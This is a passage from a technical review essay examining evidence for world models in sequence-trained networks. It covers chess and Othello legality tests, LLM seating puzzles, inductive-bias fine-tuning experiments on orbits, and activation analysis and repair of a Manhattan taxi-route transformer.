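The zero is weaker evidence against a world model than it looks. Each continuation runs to the end of the game, and about one in twenty of this network's top predictions was illegal even on ordinary games, so at least one disagreement among 30 continuations is close to certain. The boards in the test also came from random games, which are very different from championship play. And training on expert games doesn't push a network to separate illegal moves from terrible ones, since those games contain neither. The network's distinction scores, 0.65 for precision and 0.27 for recall, are low but clearly above the untrained network's 0.02 and 0.14.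 These results would fit either a local model of the positions that experts reach or a set of heuristics for those positions.

Finally, the researchers tested language models on puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. Each statement is a clue, such as who sits where or how far apart two people are. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. The researchers first checked whether each model could solve puzzles with enough clues to fix every seat. To test compression, they gave a model two different lists of clues that allowed the same arrangements, then asked whether each of up to five further statements was still possible. The model failed if it accepted a statement after one list and rejected it after the other.

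| Language model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

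These models came out between March 2023 and April 2024, so the scores don't show what language models can do in late 2026. The paper also reports the highest compression score inconsistently, though this doesn't change the general finding. The score is at most 40 percent in the text and at most 0.35 in the appendix, but the table lists 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. The highest score among the other seven models is 0.35, so the researchers may have added that Qwen model late without updating the text.

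GPT-4 is the most striking case. It solved every complete puzzle but passed the compression test for only 21 percent of states. Here too, one disagreement among the five answers is enough to fail. If the answers were independent, a score of 0.21 would correspond to agreement on about 73 percent of individual statements. Random guessing would produce agreement on half of them and a score of 0.03. So GPT-4's answers did depend on the state, though not reliably. Llama 2 scored 0.08, not far above chance.

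### Opponents that look for errors

A sample of continuations can miss failures that are rare but easy to provoke. Balogh and Jelasity searched for such failures in chess. They tested 24 networks, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

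The simplest training method was ordinary next-token prediction. An alternative spread the target probability evenly over all legal tokens, so that the networks would learn the difference between a bad move and an illegal one. The researchers ran each method with and without training a probe for the board at the same time.

Each network then played Black from 1,000 openings of ten moves, while White chose among the legal moves by one of five methods. The table shows how often two of the networks, both trained by ordinary next-token prediction, broke the rules. Both played legal moves about 99.9 percent of the time in ordinary test games. The last column gives results after an opening of 60 random moves.

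| How White chooses its moves | Random games (10 million) | Human games | Human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own favourite | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| The move the network finds least likely | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| The move that most misleads the board probe | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply likeliest | 97% | about 39% | 86% |

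The method in the last row is by far the strongest. Picking the least likely move, which Vafa and colleagues used for their harder detours, did no better here than picking at random.

These percentages count any violation, including a network's prediction that the game is over when it isn't. These false endings account for about half of the 97 percent for the network trained on random games, and for most of the first-row failures for the network trained on human games. About 70 percent of the human games in the training data end early, usually because a player resigns, so predicting an early end often reflects good imitation of the data rather than a faulty model of the board.

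The adversary can also succeed often even if the network rarely makes errors. Games between the strongest opponent and the network trained on random games lasted about 52 moves after the opening, so White moved about 26 times. The adversary had about 30 legal moves to choose from each time, so it examined close to 800 positions per game. The network makes an illegal move in about one position in 700, so the adversary could expect to find an error in most games even if the errors were scattered at random.

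The search mainly shows where the errors are, which an average does not. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the games with networks that sampled from their four most likely tokens, and the adversary succeeded about as often as before or more often. Such a small change in how the network picks its moves should often avoid isolated errors, so they infer that the adversary finds whole regions where the network's knowledge has gaps. Networks trained on random games, or with targets spread over all legal tokens, mostly fail on king moves, whose legality depends on enemy pieces all over the board, while networks trained by next-token prediction on large sets of skilled games mostly fail on pawn moves.

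The network trained on human games seemed the most reliable until the researchers began the games with random moves that no human would play. Its failure rate against the strongest opponent then rose from about 39 to 86 percent. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that it has not learned the abstract rules of chess. A local model that is accurate for positions people reach would produce this result, but so would an access failure, if a strange history made the board harder for the network to work out. Failure rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

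Some of the most dramatic failure rates have more to do with the length of the games than with chess. The network with the highest rate of legal moves, 99.98 percent, learned from human games with targets spread over all legal tokens, but it broke the rules in 91 percent of games against random moves. Those games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, and the researchers report that networks of this kind collapse suddenly once a game passes 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. They take this as a sign that the networks have no representation of the board independent of the game's length.

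The chess networks may fail in long games simply because of how they encode position in the input. They learn a separate code for each position, as does the maze-solving network Stan, which also failed on inputs longer than any in its training. When Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 networks with a different way of encoding position, some could still predict legal moves after move 150. None of those networks was sound either, so position encoding doesn't explain the errors in shorter games.

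### Whether the chess networks use the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that most of their networks do not use the board that a probe can read from them. Part of their evidence is that an adversary that made the probe much less accurate was weak against the networks, which often went on playing legal moves. The probe's errors also rarely explain the illegal moves that the networks did play against this adversary, because those moves were usually illegal on the decoded board as well. For the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14 percent of these illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board.

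The other evidence comes from gradients. For a given game, one can compute the direction of change in the activations that would improve the next-move prediction, and the direction that would improve the probe's reading of the board. If the predictions depended on the decoded board, the two directions should partly align. They were almost perpendicular in all 24 networks, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means exactly perpendicular.

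But the researchers probed only the last layer. After that layer, the network just converts activations into probabilities, so if it uses the board to choose a move, it must already have done so. The board decoded there could be left over from earlier layers, and changing it would then have no effect on the move. Edits by Karvonen in chess and by Hazineh and colleagues in Othello support this explanation, since they worked in the middle layers and had almost no effect at the end. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network represents its position most clearly at layer 18 of 48. The perpendicular gradients therefore show that the final step ignores the decoded board, but not whether the middle layers use one.

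The illegal moves of networks trained together with a probe are harder to explain. In the one trained on human games, the probe decoded practically every square correctly. When the adversary that targets the probe provoked an illegal move, the move was legal on the decoded board only 2 percent of the time. Although this network's last layer usually contained the correct board, the strongest adversary still made it play an illegal move in about 35 percent of games, almost as often as the version trained without a probe.

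That shows that the network had some information about the state. But the board may have become available too late to influence the move, or the network may have computed it separately because the probe's training rewarded this. Editing the middle layers, as Karvonen did, would show whether these networks also have a board they use.

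## What a network assumes when taught a new task

Another way to look for a world model is to teach the network a new task and see what it assumes. A few examples don't determine how a rule applies to other cases, so the learner has to make assumptions, which are called its *inductive bias*. For example, someone who learned that certain Othello boards count as "red" and others as "blue" would assume that a board's colour doesn't depend on the moves that led to it.

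In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues test what a network assumes when it is taught a new task. They take a network that has already learned to predict sequences and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a small dataset for the new task. Then they look at its predictions for inputs outside that dataset, and repeat this with many datasets. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible functions. A method can only be good at learning some functions, and a network with a world model should be good at learning functions of the world's state.

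### Random labels on the line

On the five-cell line, each new task assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to each cell. The network learns the task from 100 histories, each labelled according to its final cell. The researchers use 100 such tasks and start from the same pretrained network each time.

Let m_D(x) be the label the network gives to history x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and let φ(x) be the cell where x ends. The two scores are

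R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB, the bias towards *respecting* state, is the chance that two histories ending in the same cell get the same label. D-IB, the bias towards *distinguishing* state, is the chance that two histories ending in different cells get different labels. Both are averages over pairs of histories and over datasets.

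Suppose a fine-tuned network labels each history using only the last move. RLR and RRL both end in cell 2, but they get different labels whenever the network labels R and L differently, which lowers R-IB. RRL ends in cell 2 and RRRL in cell 3, but they always get the same label, which lowers D-IB. A network that gave every history the same label would have a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB.

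Because the labels are random, two different cells share a label half the time, so even an ideal network would have a D-IB of 0.5 by this formula. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get. The scores depend only on which histories share a state, so they can't be affected by the choice between "black" and "mine" that distorted the early Othello probe results.

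### Scores on the line and in Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested transformers, as well as RNNs, LSTMs, Mamba and Mamba-2, which read tokens in order while carrying a running summary. The pretrained networks' top predictions were always legal on the line and were legal at least 99.2 percent of the time in Othello. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same designs on the new tasks from random parameters. The table shows the score without pretraining, then an arrow, then the score with pretraining.

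| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

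On the line, pretraining made every network label cells more consistently, but no network's R-IB came close to 1. If 0 stands for coin flips, the transformer's score of 0.48 means that two histories ending in the same cell got the same label about 74 percent of the time. A network that relied on the cell would do better, because the 100 examples label each of the five cells many times and it would not have to guess. The scores were high on a line of two cells and fell as the researchers lengthened the line.

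The Othello scores are harder to interpret. In ordinary games, two histories almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognizing reordered moves. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 openings that all reorder the moves leading to one board. But 100 labelled positions can leave many boards in those openings without a label. Even a network with a perfect model of the board would have to guess those labels, and it could reasonably give similar boards the same label, which would lower its D-IB.

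The scores also change so much with the amount of labelled data that they can't be measuring the pretrained network alone. The Othello transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 with 10 examples to 0.58 with 500, while its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks to answer three ordinary questions about the board, such as whether it holds more black or more white discs. Pretraining helped all five designs on all three questions. On the disc question, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 percent. Yet in the random-label tests, pretraining had not improved the transformer's R-IB score and had worsened its D-IB score.

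The researchers report that networks with better scores transfer better. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and give its correlations with accuracy on the three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Calculating the correlations from the published scores for all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with better ratios had lower accuracy. The untrained RNN is an outlier, with a ratio of about 23 when no other exceeds 5, but the correlations stay negative without it. So for Othello, the random-label scores do not predict how well a network learns useful facts about the board.

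### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't generalize by state, they may generalize by groups of states. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states with the same legal next moves, since pretraining rewards predicting those moves. They fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board, and when the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that the encoded board is weakest on squares that don't affect the next move.

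They also split D-IB by whether the two states in a pair have the same legal moves. On the line, the pairs with the same legal moves are those among cells 2, 3 and 4. The transformer scored 0.63 on these pairs and 0.71 on the others. In Othello, it scored 0.46 and 0.63. All five designs scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both worlds, and the gap reached 0.28 for the Othello RNN.

The effect is in the direction a coarse model predicts, but it is too small. A network that had merged cells 2, 3 and 4 would always give them the same label and score 0 on those pairs. The lowest score on the line was 0.63, so the networks treat these cells as similar but still distinguish them.

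Nearness could also explain the gap on the line. Cells 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are 1.3 cells apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 cells apart. A network that represented all the cells in the right order but sometimes confused neighbours would produce the same pattern. Comparing cells 2 and 3 with cells 1 and 2 would help test this explanation, because both pairs are neighbours but only cells 2 and 3 have the same legal moves. Nearness may also matter in Othello, where boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than other boards.

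A confirmed bias towards legal moves would not rule out a finer model, since Beckmann and colleagues found grouping by legal moves in the taxi network alongside a detailed map that the network uses.

### Orbits without gravity

The best-known use of the test comes from astronomy. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet,

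F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would get as far as Newton.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Every system was written as a sequence of positions, for a total of 20 billion tokens. On new systems, the transformer predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999.

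Because orbital states vary continuously, the researchers replaced "same label or not" with a measure of how close two predictions are:

I(x, x′) = −E_D[ (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² ]

Here E_D is the average over 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of the masses, velocities and positions. The network was compared with an oracle that received these quantities directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

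They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, giving it 1 percent of the true values. Its predictions were poor, while an oracle that copied from the two most similar states did well. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched its predictions. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of test systems, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When given the oracle's predictions, the program found Newton's law every time.

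Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it builds a different law for each sample. That would be a case of plural models, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. All five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If the network had several laws, each for its own kind of orbit, every sample would contain much the same mixture of them. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions, and the search for one settles on a different bad formula each time. For example, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) is practically constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The result fits a fine-tuned network that predicts forces by heuristics better than one that switches between laws.

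The comparison with the oracle was also uneven. The oracle was given the planet's mass, m₁, which the network couldn't infer from positions alone because a light planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass. To help the network, the researchers included two labelled forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, but it would have had to work out each planet's mass from these and store it. The missing masses can't be the whole explanation for the network's errors, because its predictions were still poor in the solar-system test, where the researchers had scaled the forces so that the planet's mass dropped out. A network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from their paths, produced another wrong law, m₁/exp(r).

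### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. Each token starts with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the coordinates from these lists in the released network, the R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

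In a simpler world with one coordinate, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The obvious fix is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when a network feeds its own predictions back in as input. With plain numbers, nothing corrects these errors, and simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to correct them. With a well-chosen amount of noise, networks given plain numbers beat those given bins at every dataset size.

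Better predictions still didn't lead the network to learn Newton's law. Whether a network learned it depended on its *context*, the number of past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts and probed them for the gravitational force and the quantities that describe an ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

| Context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
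|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A network with a long context can fit an ellipse through the past positions and continue the curve. With two positions it can't fit the ellipse directly, but physics offers another route. For a short time step Δt,

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a_t Δt²

where r_t is now the planet's position at step t and a_t is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The network already has r_t and r_{t−1}, so the acceleration is all it has left to compute.

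This makes the score of 0.999 less impressive than it looks. Subtracting 2r_t − r_{t−1} from an accurate prediction leaves the force, up to a constant, so a linear probe could find the force in almost any two-position network that predicts well. By the standard of Li and colleagues, a quantity this easy to recover from the output hardly counts as emergent.

The long-context network lacks the model that the researchers postulated, at least in precise form, but it has another that suits its simulated world. Because the star's pull follows the same law in every simulated system, a planet's ellipse and its place on it determine its future as completely as its position and velocity do. The network describes the same state in different coordinates, and its long-range predictions were better than those of the two-position network. Newton's description would work better if another heavy body passed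 by or a collision knocked the planet off course, because an ellipse fitted to the earlier path would then be wrong.

So a network can fail a test for one world model because it has another. This could have happened in the orbit version of the inductive bias test, where the labels were linear functions of masses, velocities and positions. A network that encodes those quantities can learn such labels more easily than one that encodes ellipses. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires researchers to name a candidate model in advance.

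Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler data and probed them without editing their activations, so they did not show that the original orbit network had Kepler's model. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa said that his team was asking whether models have made the leap from prediction to world models, not whether they can. Liu and colleagues answered only the second question.

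### Whether failed transfer shows absence

Research on language had already distinguished between whether a model has a feature and whether it tends to use it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, a positive label could mean that the main verb ended in "-ing" or that "the" came before "a". They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules disagreed. Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rules when only those fitted the labels, but followed the superficial rules when both fitted. Only the model pretrained on about 30 billion words followed the grammatical rules with some regularity.

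How many counterexamples a network needs depends on how easily it can extract each feature. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) taught small networks to classify strings of numbers in which a misleading symbol usually accompanied the right answer. When the correct feature was as easy to extract as the misleading one, counterexamples in 0.1 percent of the training data were enough. When it was much harder to extract, the networks kept making mistakes even when counterexamples were common. Likewise, a network on the five-cell line could label histories by the last move even with the cell available, if the move is easier to extract and fits most of the 100 examples.

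Sometimes a failure to transfer does reveal a defect in how the network stored what it learned. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorized invented biographies word for word and then learned to answer questions about half of the people. Asked about the other half, it gave the right birth date only 33 percent of the time and did poorly on other facts. The paper attributes this to disorganized storage. The network had stored the information, but in a form closer to a lookup table than to a world model. In other cases the problem is the fine-tuning data. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves that, for a simple transformer, fine-tuning need not revisit every stored fact but has to cover enough of the directions in which pretraining encoded them.

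In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network's pretrained parameters unchanged. The table shows how well each method's force predictions correlated with the true forces in systems unlike those used for training.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
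| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The network had therefore computed much of what determines the force, despite the poor map in its input tokens. Fine-tuning damaged this computation. The neurons that changed most became worse at tracking the planet's speed and distance, but not its mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this damage to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could fit the examples using shortcuts.

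That explanation fits the solar-system test better than it fits the five formulas, because the formulas came from a network fine-tuned on thousands of systems with different stars. If the probe learned from the more varied pretraining data, as the paper's general procedure implies, the comparison also varies both the data and whether the network's parameters change. Fine-tuning on equally varied data would show how much of the damage comes from changing the parameters. The frozen network's high score may also be partly a by-product of accurate prediction, for the same reason as in the two-position networks.

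Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict how simulated supernovae develop. A linear probe for the energy of the gas reached a correlation of only about 0.2. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the correlation was 0.71. The network had learned the new task from the new data, so the higher correlation is little evidence of what it had learned before.

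Failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model. Success is also weak evidence that it had one before fine-tuning, unless an untrained network does clearly worse on the same data. The probe found information about the force in the orbit network, but nobody has shown that the network uses it to predict positions. Researchers could test this by editing the planet's encoded distance from the star, without changing the network's parameters, and checking whether the predicted path bends as Newton's law requires.

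## Inside the Manhattan taxi model

Nobody could tell from the taxi networks' routes alone whether a network had a bad map or had a good map and lost its place on it. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the network trained on random walks, the one whose routes had produced the map with the impossible streets. It has 48 layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers.

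### Intersections and streets

The researchers first looked for a pattern of activations that stands for each intersection. They ran the network on many rides, averaged the activations at one layer over all visits to an intersection v, and subtracted the average over all intersections:

u_v = c_v − c̄

Here c_v is the average for the intersection, c̄ is the overall average, and u_v is the intersection's direction. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. This method was right 99.7 percent of the time at layer 18, slightly more often than a linear probe.

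Because an average can hide gaps, they also scored each intersection separately. No neighbourhood is missing on ordinary rides. Of the 4,497 intersections that came up in new rides, 99.6 percent decoded correctly on at least 90 percent of visits, and the worst decoded correctly on 78 percent.

The next experiment tested whether the network uses these directions. The researchers chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to get there. They drove the taxi to X and edited the activations h once, at layer 11, to move its encoded position to T:

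h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

The moves in the input still led to X. If the network relies on the encoded position, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93 percent of 200 such scenes, compared with 0 percent without the edit and 8 percent when the edit used the directions of random intersections. The researchers then tried all 24,877 suitable scenes. For 94.0 percent of the 4,202 intersections they could test, this "teleportation" worked in more than half of the scenes.

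A table of legal moves for each intersection could pass this test too, but it wouldn't be a map, because a map also specifies where each move leads. The directions do contain such a table. When the researchers passed each intersection's average activations at layer 31 straight to the network's output step, they recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4 percent of intersections.

The researchers tested for these connections in two experiments. In the first, they gave the network a short artificial input with average activations, inserted the direction for one intersection and added a single move. The direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets, and the correct intersection was among the top five of 4,516 candidates for 93.3 percent. In the second, they trained eight linear probes, one per compass direction, to predict from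 an ordinary ride which intersection a move would lead to. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the predictions were right 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent for probes trained on shuffled answers.

The evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for intersections. The two experiments can also give conflicting results. In a smaller network, the top-five score in the first experiment fell from 59 to 32 percent between training steps 30,000 and 300,000, while the probe's accuracy rose from 72 to 83 percent. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more because the artificial input lacks the earlier positions that the network normally uses. But a probe can't show that the network uses the connections the probe detects. The inserted directions do show an effect inside the network, but they leave about a quarter of the streets unconfirmed.

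### Tracking position and finding the way

The network computes the taxi's position from its own earlier estimates of it. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers erased the encoded position at every earlier move, and accuracy for the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Accuracy was 60 percent when they kept only the most recent earlier position and 92 percent when they kept the last six. Erasing the signals for the past moves hardly changed accuracy.

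To reach a destination, the network also needs to know which legal move leads towards it. For this it has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the bearing θ_b of the destination, averaged the activations in each group (μ_b), and combined the averages into two axes:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b

v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

The activations at any moment give an angle relative to these axes. At layer 16, this angle differed from the true bearing by a median of 18 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing.

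The needle also steers the taxi. When the researchers set it to a chosen bearing for up to 12 moves, the taxi's course differed from that bearing by a median of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99 percent of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away on only 23 percent of rides, down from 94 percent. Removing two random axes instead made no difference.

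The network normally wanders because it learned from random walks. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, its successful routes were 3.7 times as long as the shortest path. The researchers found another direction in the activations that controls this wandering. Adjusting it cut the ratio to 1.26, and 89 percent of rides still ended at the destination. Finding nearly direct routes after training only on random walks would be hard without fairly good knowledge of the city.

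### How overlapping directions cause errors

The network has to represent 4,516 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to each other, so some of the intersections' directions must overlap. Storing more features than there are perpendicular directions is known as *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* treats superposition as a useful theory that researchers have not tested much, but in the taxi network they can measure the overlap directly, and it is greater than it has to be. 244 dimensions contain 90 percent of the variation among the intersection directions, and the average angle between an intersection and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees.

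The five-cell line shows why overlap is risky. A network could store the five cells in two dimensions by spacing their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A signal of strength 10 for cell 3 would also produce a reading of about 3 for each of the two cells next to it on the circle. Noise would have to add about 7 to one of those readings before that reading exceeded cell 3's. If the signal dropped to 4, adding less than 3 would be enough.

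In general, let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection and θ the angle between its direction and that of a wrong one. The wrong intersection automatically gets a reading of w cos θ, so it becomes the strongest when noise adds more than

w(1 − cos θ)

For repairs to the taxi network, the researchers took 509 as a healthy signal strength. At that strength, noise must exceed 178 for an intersection with a cosine of 0.65 to win, and 468 for a nearly unrelated one with a cosine of 0.08. A healthy signal therefore keeps out unrelated intersections much better than similar ones. If the signal drops to 171, noise of 157 is enough for the nearly unrelated intersection to win.

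Mistakes between similar intersections are mostly harmless because intersections with similar directions in the network tend to have the same legal moves. The researchers sorted intersections into 104 groups with identical legal moves, and about 91 percent were closer to their own group's average direction than to any other group's. That figure is somewhat inflated because each average includes the intersection being compared, but the intersection with the closest direction also had the same legal moves 61 percent of the time. If the network mistakes a corner where only N and E are legal for another such corner, its next turn will still be legal, and the positions it encoded earlier can correct the mistake before it matters.

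On difficult trips, the network represented a wrong intersection most strongly at 1.5 percent of steps, and about two thirds of the time it returned to the right one within five moves. In the slips from which it recovered, the median cosine was 0.65, and the right and wrong intersections typically had the same legal moves. Grouping intersections by legal moves, which looked like a defect in the fine-tuning experiments, thus protects the taxi network from some of its errors.

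### Deep in a ride and far from the goal

The trips used to draw the strange map had origins and destinations a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network also takes indirect routes, so it was often late in a ride with a long way still to go. Beckmann and colleagues call a moment *deep-and-far* if the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 percent of moments in ordinary rides are deep-and-far, compared with 5.4 percent on these trips, where such moments account for 57 percent of the illegal turns. An illegal turn is about 24 times as common in a deep-and-far moment as in any other moment on these trips.

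The signal for the current position drops sharply in these conditions, while noise grows as the ride goes on. The researchers don't know why the signal drops. Replacing a nearby destination in the input with a distant one, while keeping the rest of the ride the same, weakened it in 87 percent of cases.

Researchers sorted 1,681 illegal turns by what had gone wrong, then removed the noise from the encoded position to measure how much the probability of an illegal turn fell.

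| Failure | Share of illegal turns | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A partly similar intersection becomes strongest, but has different legal moves | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The right intersection is strongest, but weaker wrong ones still promote an illegal turn | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection becomes strongest | 63% |
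| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop the ride appears far from the goal, and the encoded position is noisy | 74% |

Most of the remaining 6.5 percent were turns to which the network gave almost no probability but which came up by chance in sampling.

The evidence for silent slips as a category is weaker than it appears in the table. An illegal turn counted as a silent slip if it was legal at any of the wrong intersections among the 13 strongest. The turn was legal at a randomly chosen intersection 32 percent of the time, so a random set of about that size would nearly always include an intersection where it was legal. The turn was legal at the single strongest wrong intersection in 55 percent of cases, which is better evidence for the category, as is the effect of removing the noise.

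The researchers could also cause the failures. They weakened the position signal and added noise at moments when the network had the right intersection, and it began to make illegal turns. In another experiment, they pushed the activations towards a particular wrong intersection. Up to 48 percent of the network's preferred turns became illegal, and all of those turns were legal at the intersection they had pushed towards.

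### Strengthening the correct position

If the network has a usable map but loses track of the taxi's position, supplying the correct position should help. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the taxi's true intersection to the activations at layer 11. The share of difficult trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. With adversarial detours at three quarters of turns, the success rate rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

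This is the clearest demonstrated case of an access failure. The edit changed none of the network's parameters and supplied only a position, in the network's own encoding. That would not have helped if the network had stored nothing about its intersections.

The repair is far from complete, though. It eliminated about two thirds of the trips with illegal turns, but only about a quarter of the failures with detours and a third of the failed compression pairs. Some of the other detour failures don't involve illegal turns, since without the repair about 11 percent of those rides stopped in the wrong place. The added direction also encodes the intersection's legal moves, so the improvement is better evidence for the table of legal moves than for the streets. The researchers had to work out the true position themselves, so the experiment doesn't give the network a way to recover by itself.

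### What the original tests measured

The compression test was meant to show whether the network represents two routes as having reached the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues checked this directly in 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. The network therefore represented the correct location when the continuations began, and the disagreements between them arose later.

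The failures mostly depend on how hard the rest of the trip is. The score fell for more distant destinations as illegal turns rose, from 0.06 per thousand moves for the nearest destinations to 9.2 for the farthest. Length can't explain most of the drop, although longer continuations offer more chances to fail. The typical continuation was 72 moves for destinations 21 to 30 moves away and 85 for those more than 60 away, while the score fell from 0.82 to 0.17.

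Two teams also got different compression scores for the same two smaller networks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reported 0.65 and 0.71, while Beckmann and colleagues, who used the original test's code, measured 0.52 and 0.56.

But compression must measure more than how often a network loses its place. The first of those smaller networks slipped about a third as often as the large one and made illegal turns on only 3.3 percent of difficult trips, compared with 8.5 percent, yet the two networks had almost the same compression scores, 0.523 and 0.524. The test's fixed threshold, which turns small differences in probability into failures, may account for many of the other failures.

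So a low compression score is poor evidence that this network's map is wrong. But the original conclusion still holds under the behavioural definition of recovery, because the network gives wrong continuations after some histories.

The reconstructed map needs a similar correction, because the control that Vafa and colleagues ran didn't match how the network fails. They put one random wrong direction into a fifth of otherwise correct routes. The network's errors cluster in deep-and-far conditions, and they can occur because the network has encoded a position somewhere else in the city, which may also make the following turns wrong.

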